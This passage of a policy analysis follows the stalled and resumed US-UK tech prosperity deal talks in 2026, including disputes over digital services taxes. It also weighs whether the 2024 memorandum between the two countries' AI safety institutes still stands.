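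Talks restarted in February 2026. Miller (2026), in *US-UK tech prosperity deal talks resume with focus on nuclear and fusion*, reported that the early discussions centred on nuclear energy, with no similar emphasis on AI. UK ministers still spoke well of the deal. Martuscelli (2026), in *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*, reported that in June Peter Kyle, by then Business Secretary, proposed a similar partnership with the EU.

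Trump then increased trade pressure again by threatening 100% tariffs on countries with digital taxes, and by August the British government was willing to reconsider its own (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). In late October, Kirkwood wrote that the deal had "tentatively returned to the negotiating table" but that talks on the tax and on online safety remained stalled (2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*). Companies had also abandoned some of the investment they had pledged alongside the deal. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the deal is fully back in operation or that the ministerial working group has met.

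### Whether the memorandum still stands

The institutes kept working together while the deal was on hold. Both took part in the international network's San Diego meeting the month the deal was suspended, and they published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 while ministers were still arguing about taxes. The trade dispute does not seem to have visibly affected their testing.

The September interruption concerned control of new American models, and officials did not cite Britain's digital tax as a reason for it. That same week, the two governments announced a new partnership on AI and autonomous systems. According to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026), it joins an AI taskforce in the British Ministry of Defence with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Neither country's AI institute has a stated role in it. Washington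 evidently still wanted to work with Britain on AI, though it chose to do this work through the armed forces.

Neither government appears to have said publicly whether the 2024 memorandum still stands, has ended or has been replaced. The UK government web page for the summary suggests that it still stands. In January 2026 the page had no withdrawal notice, only a label marking it as a publication of the Sunak government. That label identifies who issued a document and does not cancel it.

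The other evidence is in the technology deal, where the two governments stated that nothing in it was "intended to alter or affect any existing agreements" between them. It is arguable whether this protects the memorandum, because British drafters usually keep the word "agreement" for binding texts and may have meant treaties such as the nuclear one. Even if so, the sentence does not cancel anything, and a government that wanted to replace the memorandum would more naturally have named it.

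The memorandum has also arguably lapsed in practice, though not formally. Anthropic cited it in June 2024, but the official accounts of the later joint tests of public models do not mention it. Officials in both countries now describe the relationship in terms adopted in 2025, and the institutes get access to models through agreements with companies.

Most likely, the memorandum still exists and hardly anyone relies on it. This has no practical effect on most of the institutes' work, because they can test a public model or write guidance together without a memorandum. The exception is information sharing, which the 2025 clause on the institutes does not cover. If the memorandum has lapsed, the two governments have no published commitment that their institutes will share findings with each other.
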